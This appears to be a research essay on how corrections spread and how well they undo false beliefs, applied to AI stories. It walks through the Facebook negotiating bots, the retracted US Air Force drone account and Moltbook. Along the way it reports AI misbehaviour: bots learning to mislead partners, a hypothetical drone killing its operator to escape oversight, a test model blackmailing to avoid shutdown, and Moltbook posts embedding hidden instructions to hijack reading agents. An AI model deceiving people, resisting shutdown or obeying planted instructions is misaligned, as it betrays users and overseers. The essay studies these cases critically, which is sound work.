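Researchers could isolate the effect of being late by comparing first studies with later ones that confirm them, matched by journal and publicity. They could isolate the effect of contradicting a finding by comparing later studies that confirm it with later studies that contradict it. Registered reports suit this second comparison because the journal reviews the plan before anyone collects data, so null and positive results appear in the same journal. Raters could judge how surprising each possible result would be before they know which one occurred, so that hindsight can't distort their ratings. The cleanest way to test the effect of publicity is an experiment in which a university or journal issues press releases for a random half of its replications and researchers compare the coverage.

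Researchers could compare corrections that weakened claims of AI misalignment with corrections that strengthened them, using only corrections that the same company published on its own website and promoted to a similar degree. This would hold publicity roughly constant without an experiment.

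## A model of how a correction spreads

Even if journals and newspapers published a correction and everyone who heard it changed their mind at once, some people would never hear it and would go on believing the original claim. *The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks* (LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor, 2021) presents a simple computer model of how this happens, meant to apply to both withdrawn scientific findings and corrected news stories.

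### Three states and random meetings

Each person in the model is neutral (has heard nothing), holds the false claim, or knows of its retraction. A run starts with one person who holds the claim, one who knows of the retraction, and everyone else neutral. At each time step the computer picks a person at random and pairs them with one of their contacts. In the simplest version, anyone can meet anyone. The result depends on who meets:

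- When someone who holds the claim meets a neutral person, the neutral person adopts the claim.
- When someone who holds the claim meets someone who knows of the retraction, the first person gives up the claim and can now pass on the retraction.
- When someone who knows of the retraction meets a neutral person, nothing happens.

The last rule produces most of the model's surprising results. LaCroix and colleagues base it on the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that people try to say what is relevant to the conversation. A new finding may interest anyone, but learning that a study was wrong means little to someone who has never heard of it.

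Three equations approximate these rules for a large population in which everyone mixes. They are a simplified illustration and do not appear in the original paper. Let n be the share of people who are neutral, f the share who hold the false claim, and r the share who know of the retraction. Each person has on average one meeting per unit of time.

- dn/dt = −nf (neutral people adopt the claim)
- df/dt = nf − fr (the claim gains neutral people and loses those who hear of the retraction)
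- dr/dt = fr (people who held the claim learn of the retraction)

The middle equation can also be written df/dt = f(n − r). Therefore, f grows as long as neutral people (n) outnumber those who know of the retraction (r), and falls afterwards. Because n can only fall and r can only rise, the decline never reverses, and f shrinks toward zero.

The equations also give the size of the peak. At any moment n falls by the same percentage as r rises, so their product stays constant. If 98% of people start out neutral, 1% hold the claim and 1% know of the retraction, nr is always 0.0098. At the peak n and r are equal, at about 0.099 each, which leaves 80% of people holding the claim. At the end nobody holds it, about 99% know of the retraction and 1% have never heard of either. So most people can believe a claim for a while even if its retraction is available from the start and eventually reaches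 nearly everyone.

The same calculation gives a peak of 43% in a group of 10 and 94% in a group of 1,000, close to the simulation averages of 40% and 90%. In a small group, the person who knows of the retraction is more likely to meet the first few believers before those believers tell anyone else. LaCroix and colleagues also proved that false belief eventually disappears from any network in which a chain of contacts links everyone, as long as people never stop sharing.

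These rules assume that the claim and the correction pass equally easily from one person to the next. Kortchemski (2013), in *A predator-prey SIR type dynamics on large complete graphs*, worked out what happens when they don't. In a very large population, a claim that spreads faster than its correction almost certainly reaches everybody, and one that spreads more slowly almost certainly dies out before it does. At equal speeds, the two outcomes are equally likely. But a slower claim can still reach nearly everyone. If the correction spreads twice as fast as the claim in a population of a million, only about a thousand people never hear the claim. Under these rules, a correction can reach only people who have already heard the claim, so a faster correction shortens the time people are wrong much more than it reduces the number who are ever wrong.

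### When people stop sharing

People eventually stop discussing old news, so LaCroix and colleagues ran a version in which each person passes on what they have heard for only a fixed number of time steps after hearing it. With 100 people and one pairing per step, a person has about two meetings every 100 steps.

| Steps of sharing | Average meetings per person | Typical outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8 | The retraction replaces the claim |
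| 200 to 300 | 4 to 6 | Some people keep the false claim permanently |
| 75 to 100 | 1.5 to 2 | The claim spreads but the retraction does not |
| 25 | 0.5 | Neither spreads |

In this model, false belief persists even though no one is biased or stubborn, because some people hear the claim and then, by chance, never meet anyone who is still talking about the retraction. The retraction starts at a disadvantage because the first person who knows of it has to find a believer within a few meetings, while the first believer can pass the claim to almost anyone. These are average results, and single runs vary widely. Sometimes the claim never catches on, and sometimes the retraction reaches nearly everyone by luck.

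### Why widely known claims should be easier to retract

Because retractions pass only to people who believe the claim, someone who knows of a retraction can pass it to nearly everyone they meet when most people believe the claim, but to hardly anyone when few do.

Suppose one person in a group of 100 learns of a retraction and shares it for 200 steps, and the number of believers stays fixed during that time. The chance that this person meets at least one believer is about 4% if there is one believer and about 96% if there are 80. In the simulation, the claim keeps spreading during those 200 steps, so the difference is smaller but in the same direction. When LaCroix and colleagues introduced the retraction later, after the claim had spread, fewer people still held the claim at the end of the run.

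This is not a good reason to delay a correction, because in the same model delay generally increases the number of people who believe the claim at some point, and long delays lengthen the time they believe it. The benefit appears only in the final count, which leaves out anything people did while misinformed. For a claim about AI, that could include supporting a law or giving up a useful product.

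Merlino and Tabasso (2022), in *Optimal Verification of Rumors in Networks*, reach a related conclusion with a different argument. In their model, some people ignore any message that goes against their bias unless they check it. A rumor can lead such people to the truth, because those who check it discover that it is false. A more widespread rumor can therefore increase the number of people who know the truth. But Merlino and Tabasso's main argument concerns situations in which people who believe the rumor behave the same way as people who know nothing, and they find that eliminating the rumor is best if the rumor does enough harm.

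### Citations to famous papers after retraction

One of the model's authors later helped test it on real retractions. In *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2026), Memon, West and O'Connor measured how widely scientists knew a paper by its citations before retraction. They matched 5,256 papers retracted between 1990 and 2015 with unretracted papers from the same journal, year and discipline that had the same number of citations up to the year of retraction. They used the matched papers to estimate how many citations each retracted paper would have received over the next five years without the retraction.

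They measured the loss both as a number of citations and as a proportion of the expected total. These are the comparisons among papers that had at least one citation before retraction:

| Groups compared, by earlier citations | Difference in number lost | Difference in proportion lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 and 9–30 | Significant (p < 0.001) | Not significant (p = 0.29) |
| 9–30 and over 30 | Significant (p < 0.001) | Not significant (p = 0.29) |
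| 1–8 and over 30 | Significant (p < 0.001) | Significant (p = 0.03) |

The more highly cited papers lost more citations in every comparison, but this would happen even if retraction worked equally well for all papers. If every retraction halved later citations, a paper that would otherwise have received 100 would lose 50, and one that would have received 4 would lose 2. The proportion of citations lost is a better test of the model, and it supports the model only weakly. More highly cited papers lost a larger proportion, as predicted, but only the difference between the most and least cited of these three groups was significant. Papers with no citations before retraction did not follow the trend. Memon and colleagues point out that proportions are biased towards larger losses for less cited papers, since a paper that would have received one citation can easily lose 100%, while a paper that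 would have received 100 almost never will. The true effect may therefore be larger than the proportions suggest.

The data also cover online attention to 3,271 of the retracted papers in the 12 months around the retraction. Each additional earlier citation was associated with 0.168 more points of Altmetric score and 0.195 more mentions, after adjustment for field, year, journal rank, the reason for retraction and other factors. A paper with 100 more citations would be expected to receive about 17 more points and 20 more mentions. The result fits the model, but it would also fit if journalists covered the retraction of famous papers because they are famous, and nobody passed the news on in conversation. The 12 months include the half year before the retraction, so some of the mentions may be about the original finding.

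The number of years between publication and retraction had no significant effect on attention. The study therefore does not support the idea that later retractions spread better, though it did not test this directly.

Zheng and colleagues' finding that citations rose after heavy news coverage of a retraction can be consistent with these results. Zheng and colleagues compared retracted papers with one another, whereas Memon and colleagues compared them with unretracted papers. A famous paper's citations can rise after its retraction and still fall short of what they would otherwise have been. Neither study counted critical citations separately.

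### How retractions can spread well and still come too late

Memon and colleagues' results are compatible with Peng and colleagues' finding that online attention to most papers has run out before their retraction. A famous paper's retraction can prompt more new posts than an obscure paper's, even if people stopped posting about the famous paper's findings long before. Citations also continue for much longer than posts, so a retraction three years after publication may come too late to prevent any tweets but still prevent many citations.

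A retraction can also get a lot of attention compared with other retractions but very little compared with the original claim. Suppose every retraction notice receives a tenth of the attention its paper received. A paper with 2,000 mentions then gets a notice with 200, and a paper with 20 mentions gets a notice with 2. The first notice reaches far more people than the second, but the proportional gap between claim and correction is the same for both papers.

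A deeper conflict over delay depends on why people bring up a retraction. LaCroix and colleagues offer two interpretations of their rule. In the first, people who know of a retraction tell anyone they meet who believes the claim. In the second, they mention it only when somebody repeats the claim to them. The two interpretations lead to the same result if people never stop sharing. If people do stop, a late retraction can still spread under the first interpretation, even among people who have not talked about the claim for months, but it can't spread under the second because nobody repeats the claim. Peng and colleagues found that attention fades, which makes a long delay look harmful under the second interpretation. Ordinary conversation probably involves some of both.

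Speed clearly helps community notes on X, because a note is attached to the claim and doesn't need many existing believers to reach people. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) estimated that a note reduced a post's later retweets by almost half and made the post's author 80% more likely to delete it. But it also concluded that notes may come too slowly to reduce the total spread substantially.

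### Applying the model to AI stories

The rule that only people who believe a claim want to hear its correction fits AI stories less well than it fits journal papers. People who missed the original story may share a debunking that is entertaining in itself, as happened with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. LaCroix and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not cover retractions that are interesting apart from the original finding.

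If neutral people can also learn of the correction, the last equation becomes dr/dt = fr + nr, which equals r(1 − r). The share holding the claim no longer appears in it, so the correction spreads equally fast whether the claim is famous or obscure. With the same starting shares as before, the claim peaks at 17% of the population instead of 80%. Waiting for the claim to spread before correcting it no longer has any advantage and leaves more people misled. This version optimistically assumes that anyone who hears the correction first will reject the claim later. Real AI stories probably fall between the two versions, since a few debunkings appeal to outsiders but many technical reanalyses interest only people who followed the original claim.

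The model also assumes that the claim is false and that everyone accepts the correction. LaCroix and colleagues say it works best when the error has become uncontroversial, and less well for beliefs that people reason about before adopting. In a dispute over how to interpret an AI demonstration, a reader can accept the critic's facts and still keep the original belief or settle on a view in between, but the model has no state for such a reader.

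If a rebuttal persuades a believer in only half of the meetings where it comes up, it effectively spreads half as fast as the claim. Kortchemski's results suggest that in a population of a million, perhaps a thousand people would then have accepted the rebuttal by the time everyone had heard the claim, although this number varies greatly between runs of the model. The rebuttal would still win given unlimited time and repeated arguments, but it would probably reach only a small minority during a few days of public interest.

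The source of a correction also matters. LaCroix and colleagues found that on networks where people have limited sets of contacts, a retraction worked better when it came from the person who had introduced the claim, because the retraction could follow the same paths as the claim. They also found that on networks with a few very well-connected members, a retraction by the central member who had spread the claim left less false belief than one by a newcomer at the edge. An AI company that corrects its own report resembles the central member, while an independent critic with a small blog is closer to the newcomer.

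Divided audiences make this worse. In one set of simulations, two groups of 50 had about ten links between them and nearly a thousand within them. When the retraction started in the group that had not produced the claim, far more people in the other group kept their false belief. LaCroix and colleagues found little effect when the groups were less divided. A reanalysis that circulates only among people who doubt AI risk, or a warning only among people who fear it, could fail in this way if the two audiences rarely talk.

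Most people also hear about AI from news outlets and social media feeds, which the model leaves out. LaCroix and colleagues suggest that if a central source kept repeating a retraction to a large audience, the population would move closer to the case in which nobody stops sharing and false belief dies out. Such repetition could matter most for minor claims, since Memon and colleagues recommend more actively publicizing retractions of less influential work, which people are less likely to pass on by themselves.

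The relevance rule could also explain why corrections that strengthen a claim would reach more people than corrections that weaken it, even if nobody preferred alarming news. News that an AI test was misleading mainly interests people who had heard of the test, but news that an incident was worse than first reported can make sense to anyone, so it may spread like a new claim. To separate this effect from a preference for alarming news, researchers would need to compare strengthening and weakening corrections that are equally easy to understand without the original story.

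## Experiments on belief after a correction has been read

In LaCroix and colleagues' model, people give up a false claim as soon as they hear its correction. Psychologists have tested whether people do this since the 1970s by giving them a claim, withdrawing it, and then asking questions that show whether they still rely on it. Most people change their minds at least in part, but many keep reasoning from the claim after learning that it is false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

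### The warehouse fire

*Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) describes the best-known experiments on the effect. Researchers usually cite a longer article published a year later. In the first experiment, 61 students read 13 short messages about a warehouse fire. One message reported a short circuit near a closet, and message 5 stated that the closet contained oil paint and gas cylinders. One group then read in message 11 that the closet had contained no such materials. A second group read no correction, and a third read that the closet was empty and that a shop across the street sold paint and gas.

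The students wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on another task, and answered a questionnaire. Ten of the questions required them to infer something the messages had not stated, such as what might have caused the toxic fumes. Students who saw no correction gave an average of 3.88 answers that blamed carelessly stored paint and gas. Those who read the correction gave an average of 3.40, not significantly fewer, although 80% remembered it. Students who had read only about the shop gave an average of 1.13, so having paint and gas in mind was not enough to make people blame them.

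When Johnson and Seifert asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of all the students named the paint and gas. The continued influence effect therefore concerns the claims people use in their reasoning, which they may not endorse when asked. A survey that asks whether a reported AI incident happened could miss the effect.

In the second experiment, with 81 students, some of those who read the correction also learned that investigators had found gasoline-soaked rags, which suggested arson.

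| What the students read | Answers blaming paint and gas | Direct references to paint and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson, no mention of paint and gas | 2.10 | 0.29 |

The last group scored above zero in the middle column partly because any suggestion of carelessness counted. The plain correction made almost no difference, while the correction that gave another cause brought the answers close to those of students who had never heard of the paint. But the students who were given another cause still mentioned the paint and gas about as often as everyone else who had read about them.

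### How much belief a correction removes

Researchers can measure how much a correction reduces belief in a false claim by comparing people who read the correction with people who saw only the claim. They can measure how much of the claim's effect remains by comparing the correction's readers with people who never saw the claim. Suppose 20% of people believe a claim at first, 60% believe it after reading a false report, and 40% believe it after reading the correction. The correction has reduced belief by 20 percentage points, but belief is still 20 points higher than it was before the report.

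Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants to estimate how much a false claim still affects belief after a correction. The average effect was a correlation of –0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, and was only just statistically significant. On this estimate, very little of the claim's effect remains. Corrections worked less well under three conditions that are common for claims about AI: when the claim came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, and when the correction came after a delay.

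Estimates of how much a correction reduces belief vary more. *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2025) gives a reduction of 0.39 standard deviations for claims about science, compared with 1.14 to 1.33 in a broader meta-analysis from 2017. With an effect of 0.39, about 65% of people who did not read a correction believe the claim more strongly than the average person who did. For political beliefs, *Fact-Checking* (2020) found an effect of 0.29. Laboratory results may also overstate the effect, since *How to Unring the Bell* (Walter and Murphy) found that real claims were harder to correct than invented ones.

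The science figure comes from a dispute that led to corrections. Chan and Albarracín concluded in *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (2023) that attempts to debunk science misinformation were on average unsuccessful. Their average counted belief removed as positive and belief remaining as negative. In the example above, +20 and –20 would average to zero, even though the correction had undone half the damage. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, separated the two and found that corrections removed 0.48 standard deviations of belief and left 0.39. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, also objected to pooling the two, and estimated that 35% of papers citing the meta-analysis took it to show that corrections have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracín reread the same 52 papers and counted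 only six that took it that way. They defend the pooling, partly because only 28% of the experiments had measured both quantities, but they agree that corrections have an effect.

Simmons's two figures would imply that corrections remove slightly more than half of the false belief. Simmons warns against citing either figure, because the underlying studies are too different to average. Chan and Albarracín also found signs that researchers leave weak results unpublished in both kinds of study, which would make both figures too high. The evidence supports the looser conclusion that a correction usually removes a substantial part of a false belief but often leaves some.

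### Why the claim keeps its influence

One explanation is that readers build a mental model of an event in which each part explains the next. A plain correction removes the cause of the fire and leaves the explosions and fumes unexplained, and readers may prefer a discredited explanation to none. Another explanation is that readers store the claim and its correction as separate memories. A question about explosions reminds them of the paint, but they may not recall the correction.

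Simple forgetting cannot be the main cause. In Johnson and Seifert's second experiment, 95% of the students who read the plain correction remembered it, compared with 75% of those who also read about the arson, yet the first group relied on the paint far more. Retrieval failure is still possible, because someone can remember a correction when asked about it but not think of it when answering another question. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) found that reminders made the effects of corrections last longer, which fits the retrieval explanation.

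A gap in the story can't be the whole cause either. *Learning versus Unlearning*, an early version of a study by the economists Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis, used an abstract task with no story, in which participants judged probabilities from pieces of evidence. Participants changed their estimates about one-third less when the experimenters withdrew a piece of evidence than when the experimenters supplied new evidence of equal value. The published version, *Retractions*, suggests that a retraction is harder to process than new evidence, since participants took longer over it and made more mistakes.

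Giving readers an alternative cause should help under both of the psychologists' explanations, because it fills the gap and competes with the old claim in memory. Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, found that an alternative cause consistently reduced reliance on the claim in three experiments. When the correction also identified the claim it was replacing, readers sometimes answered as if they had never seen the claim, though Kan and colleagues say earlier research rarely found such complete success.

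An alternative offered with a correction has to explain the event itself. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) showed 365 Americans the warehouse story as a series of tweets. Some read a plain correction, while others also learned that the false report had been a mistake or a lie. All the corrections reduced references to the paint and gas, but the added explanations, which didn't tell readers what started the fire, had no detectable benefit.

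### What became of the backfire effect

For some years researchers worried that corrections could strengthen the beliefs they were meant to weaken. A correction might do this by repeating the claim and making it more familiar, or by offending people's political views and provoking them into defending the claim. In slides for a talk, the psychologist Ecker (2014) advised against repeating myths unnecessarily, since people who read that a flu vaccine's side effects are a myth might later remember only that the vaccine has side effects.

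Later experiments have rarely found such effects. Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023), in *The Corrections Dilemma*, cite studies from 2019 and 2020 as evidence that the effects are extremely rare. Kan and colleagues cite newer work by Ecker and others in which corrections that explicitly repeated the claim worked better than those that did not. The order of presentation also seems to matter little. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* tested the advice to put the facts both before and after the myth. In two experiments with 1,046 people, corrections worked well with or without this format. Swire-Thompson, Cook, Ecker and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion from four experiments in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*. Someone correcting a claim about AI can therefore state the claim plainly without much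 fear of spreading it.

### Headlines above accurate articles

An article that contains no false statement can also give readers a false impression. *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) tested headlines that emphasized a secondary point instead of an article's main one. In a second experiment, described in Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, 47 students read invented crime reports with a photograph of someone involved, such as the victim or the culprit. The headline was sometimes about someone other than the person pictured.

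Students rated victims more negatively when the headline was about the criminal, and criminals more positively when it was about the victim, according to 5election's *HOW HEADLINES CHANGE THE WAY WE THINK?* (2015). This happened even though the text and caption both made clear who was in the picture. The study had 47 students, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Consistent with this result, *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports*, a larger study, found that corrections were much less effective when a report had implied the false cause than when it had stated it.

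This is a particular problem for AI demonstrations. A headline such as "AI blackmails engineer to avoid shutdown" could appear above an article explaining that the engineer was fictional. The article would need no correction, but a reader who finished it might still come away with the impression that the AI fears death.

### Who issues the correction and what it costs them

Freitag and colleagues showed 2,862 people a mock Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a Canadian had become an executioner for the Islamic State. In reality, the CBC had retracted a similar story. Among people who saw no correction, 63.3% judged the claim somewhat or very accurate. The share was 53.2% among those who saw a critic question the story and 19.0% among those who saw the CBC retract it.

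These are relative falls of about 16% and 70%. If only 6% of a claim's audience sees the correction, as in the invented example at the start, the critic would change the minds of about 1% of the audience and the original source about 4%. Part of the difference comes from the wording, since the CBC admitted that its reporting had fallen short, while the critic only asked why the CBC had trusted an unreliable source. People who saw both messages believed the claim more than those who saw only the retraction. Freitag and colleagues suggest that the critic's message diluted the retraction or confused readers.

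The retraction lowered trust in the CBC by 0.11 points on a four-point scale, a small drop compared with its effect on belief. Experiments about scientists seem to show the opposite effect on trust. In *Common: Being Wrong. Less Common: Admitting It*, Fickman describes research led by the psychologist Adam Fetterman in which 500 people read about a scientist whose finding had failed to replicate. They rated the scientist as more trustworthy for admitting being wrong than for defending the finding or declining to comment.

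Much of the conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. The CBC lost trust relative to an outlet whose error nobody had mentioned, whereas everyone in Fetterman's experiment knew about the failed replication. This doesn't fully explain the conflict, because readers also trusted the CBC less when it retracted the story after the critic's message than when only the critic spoke. Perhaps they took the critic's question as mere suspicion and the retraction as proof. An AI company may therefore lose a little trust by admitting an error that is still unknown, but it could gain trust by admitting one after another group has published convincing evidence.

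People who correct others can also lose trust. Journalists who debunk a claim earn less trust than those who confirm one, according to PsyPost's *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation*. In two Chilean experiments with 1,472 people, *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* found that political fact-checks reduced false beliefs but lowered trust in news.

*Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* found that a correction to a science story worked better when it was labeled a "fact-check" than when it was labeled a "scientific disagreement". Most disputes over AI demonstrations are about interpretation, so labeling a correction accurately may make it less persuasive. There is less evidence on how failed replications affect belief in the original finding, because most studies have measured their effect on trust in psychology instead,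 as *Time for an update* (2024) points out.

### Corrections of claims about AI

No published experiment seems to have told people that an AI system misbehaved and later corrected that claim for them. The closest studies test only the alarming message. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a text warning of AI's dangers changed readers' perceptions substantially, while describing AI in human terms had only modest effects. The consultancy Engagious (2026) found that an account of the break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had a sizable persuasive effect. This account replaced warnings from AI executives, which had not convinced conservatives. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* tested corrections of misleading articles attributed to AI, not of claims about AI's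 behavior.

Applying the fire experiments to AI is therefore an inference. Suppose people read that a model blocked its own shutdown, and they conclude that it wanted to survive. The correction "the model misread its instructions" gives another cause for the behavior, as the arson did for the fire. This correction resembles an explanation that some critics of the shutdown experiments have offered. The correction "this was only a test" identifies the setting of the behavior but not its cause. It leaves a desire to survive as the only explanation available, so readers may still use that explanation to predict what the model would do in a real company, even if they remember that the story described a test.

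The prediction changes if the mistaken belief is that a real employee received a threat, because learning that researchers invented the employee and wrote the scenario does explain how the threat came about. The correction "only a test" could also work better if it were longer and showed how the researchers' setup led the model to act as it did.

An alternative explanation may persuade people whether or not it is true. In the fire experiments, the story included evidence of arson, but in a dispute over an AI system, the critic's explanation may be wrong. People could accept it just as readily, and the new false belief could also be hard to correct. Critics who can show only that the original interpretation is unproven should claim no more than that, even though the experiments suggest it will persuade fewer people than an alternative explanation would.

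Corrections that strengthen the original claim probably change beliefs more than corrections that weaken it. If readers learn that an incident involved more AI agents than first reported, they gain evidence and don't have to discard an explanation, and Gonçalves and colleagues found that people respond more to new evidence than to a retraction. Whether the original claim was positive or negative may also matter. In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections reduced the effects of negative and positive claims equally, but the negative claims had changed attitudes more before the correction, so more of their influence remained afterward.

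## AI stories withdrawn or undercut within days

A journal typically takes more than a year to retract a flawed paper, and by then most people have stopped talking about it. Corrections to three well-known AI stories appeared while people were still sharing them. The stories were about Facebook's chatbots in 2017, a US Air Force drone in 2023 and the social network Moltbook in 2026. These corrections should have succeeded if delay were the main reason corrections fail.

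### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

On June 14, 2017, Facebook published a blog post about chatbots that its researchers had trained to bargain. Two bots had to divide a few books, hats and balls between them. Each bot had its own private values for the items, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) described how the bots first imitated human negotiators and then practiced for points. The points depended only on the deal, so this practice did not reward good English. When the researchers let both bots keep learning from each other, their messages drifted into strings such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". The researchers fixed this by freezing one bot, so that the other had to bargain with a partner that still wrote like a person, and by mixing in more training on human conversations.

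So the drift and its remedy were public six weeks before the alarming headlines. Sneha (2017), in *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own Language Unfolded*, traced what happened in between. On July 14 the technology site Co.Design printed some of the bots' garbled exchange and reported that Facebook had decided to require plain English. On July 29 the website Inquisitr used the same exchange in a story reminiscent of the *Terminator* films. Tech Times followed a day later, the Indian news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and Indian outlets ran the agency's copy. Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* said that "things got out of hand". Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had quarreled in public about the dangers of AI that week, which made the story look timely.

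By August 1 the Mirror, the Sun, the Independent and the Telegraph had run versions of the Facebook chatbot story in Britain, according to The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017). The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) noted with some scorn that an Australian channel had called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency".

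The corrections came just as quickly. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, attacked the coverage in a Facebook post on July 31, two days after the Inquisitr story. Gizmodo debunked the story the same day, and the BBC and The Register followed on August 1. One section of The Hindu printed the agency story that morning, but the main section's editors had rejected it after noticing that it was a report of somebody else's report. The paper's readers' editor wrote that events proved them right within 12 hours.

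The claim that Facebook had "shut down" the bots was partly true. Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told Snopes that nobody had panicked and that the project continued, but he also said the team had stopped the experiments in which the bots drifted from English. The press had mainly invented the motive. Some debunkings blurred this point. Sneha wrote that Facebook had reprogrammed the bots rather than shut them down, while Gizmodo accepted that Facebook had shut down the conversation. They differed over what to call stopping a program and changing its settings, but a reader who saw both could easily have thought the facts were still in dispute.

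The research also contained a finding closer to misalignment than the invented language that made headlines, and nobody has withdrawn it. Lewis and colleagues reported that their bots had "learnt to deceive". A bot sometimes pretended to want an item that was worth nothing to it, so that it could later pretend to compromise by giving it up. The researchers had not designed this tactic. It emerged because they rewarded good deals and did not penalize misleading statements. The stakes were trivial because the items were imaginary, and the result doesn't show that the bots understood what lying is, but it was a real example of a system reaching its goal by misleading its partner.

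### The drone that "killed" its operator

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on May 23 and 24, 2023. According to the Society's online summary, he described a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator could forbid a strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator for getting in its way. When its trainers began deducting points for that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. Air Force Times quotes him as saying "We trained the system", which doesn't sound like a hypothetical.

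The story began to spread quickly on June 1. Slashdot's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator In USAF Simulated Test* reproduced Vice's first headline, which had no quotation marks around "Kills". The Guardian (2023) also described a virtual test "staged by the US military". Vice had put "Kills" in quotation marks by the time Channel 4 quoted the headline. Vice later changed the headline to report that Hamilton had misspoken, and added update notes dated June 2.

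The Air Force denied almost immediately that it had run any such simulation, and many outlets included the denial in their early reports. On June 2, about a day after the story went viral and nine days after the conference ended, the Society added a notice to its summary. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes the notice, in which Hamilton admits he "mis-spoke" and says the story was a thought experiment from outside the military.

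The official explanations don't quite match. An Air Force spokesperson said that others had probably taken Colonel Hamilton's remarks out of context, while Hamilton said that the mistake was his own. Channel 4 and Full Fact both noted that they could not check every simulation the US military has run. But Hamilton was the only source for the story, and after he withdrew it, no evidence remained that the test took place. That he described a hypothetical as if it had happened is a much more ordinary explanation than a cover-up, though a cover-up is possible in principle.

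Hamilton added that the Air Force had never needed to run the experiment "to realise that this is a plausible outcome". This left only an untested argument. The argument is reasonable, since a system that gains points for one thing and loses them for another may find a third way to raise its score, as Facebook's bots had done on a tiny scale. But a thought experiment can't show that any actual drone would behave this way, or how often. His remark also made the correction easier to dismiss, because people who had concluded from the story that military AI is dangerous could accept that the test never happened and still believe their conclusion.

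### Moltbook's religions and secret languages

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January 2026 as a discussion site where AI agents could post and humans could only read. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets an AI model act on its owner's computer. Within days, people were sharing screenshots in which agents founded a religion called Crustafarianism, discussed their own consciousness, called for the overthrow of humanity and asked for a secret language. Elon Musk wrote of "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was also excited, but he later called the site a "dumpster fire", according to *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026).

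Doubts about who had written the posts arose within a week of Moltbook's launch. On February 3, Kahn's article *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026) reported that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had investigated the most viral screenshots about private communication. Two led to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. The institute is best known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, so Stewart had no obvious interest in making the agents look harmless, which makes his findings more credible.

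The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the site's roughly 1.5 million agents, and that outsiders could get the credentials to post as any of them. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Huamani that he had used his own agent to register a million accounts. These findings show that people could easily have faked posts, but not that anyone faked a particular post. An owner with 88 agents, the average number, may have let all of them write without direction.

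Peter Girnus also claimed on X that he had spent 20 minutes writing a manifesto that Karpathy had shared as the work of agents. Complex's *Moltbook, a Social Network Platform for AI, Reportedly Had Humans Influencing It* repeated the claim with the caution that it might not be true. Such a claim is easy to invent, so it adds little to Stewart's evidence.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, raised the other main objection. He told Huamani that models have learned from both Reddit and science fiction, so an agent told to post on such a site will produce a Reddit comment full of science-fiction clichés about AI. If he is right, even a post that no human influenced would be poor evidence that an agent wanted to escape supervision.

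Part of the correction made Moltbook look worse. Wiz found that the site had exposed private messages and 35,000 email addresses, and another analysis found that 2.6% of posts contained hidden instructions meant to hijack the agents that read them. Kahn pointed out that OpenClaw agents can act on their owners' computers, so an agent that only imitates a plot could still do damage. The same article often reported both the security findings, which strengthened the case for concern, and the news that people were behind many of the posts, which weakened it.

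### Telling agents from people by their timing

The most systematic attempt to find out who was behind the viral posts is *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a preprint by a researcher at Tsinghua University. Li collected 226,938 posts from the site's first two weeks and examined when each account posted. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, and then decide whether to post. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, but a person can tell it to post at any time.

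Li measured regularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average. An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has an average gap of 4 hours and a ratio of about 0.2. An account with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours has the same average but a ratio of about 1.5. Li treated accounts with ratios below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as under human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15% were in the autonomous group, 55% in the human-influenced group and the rest in between.

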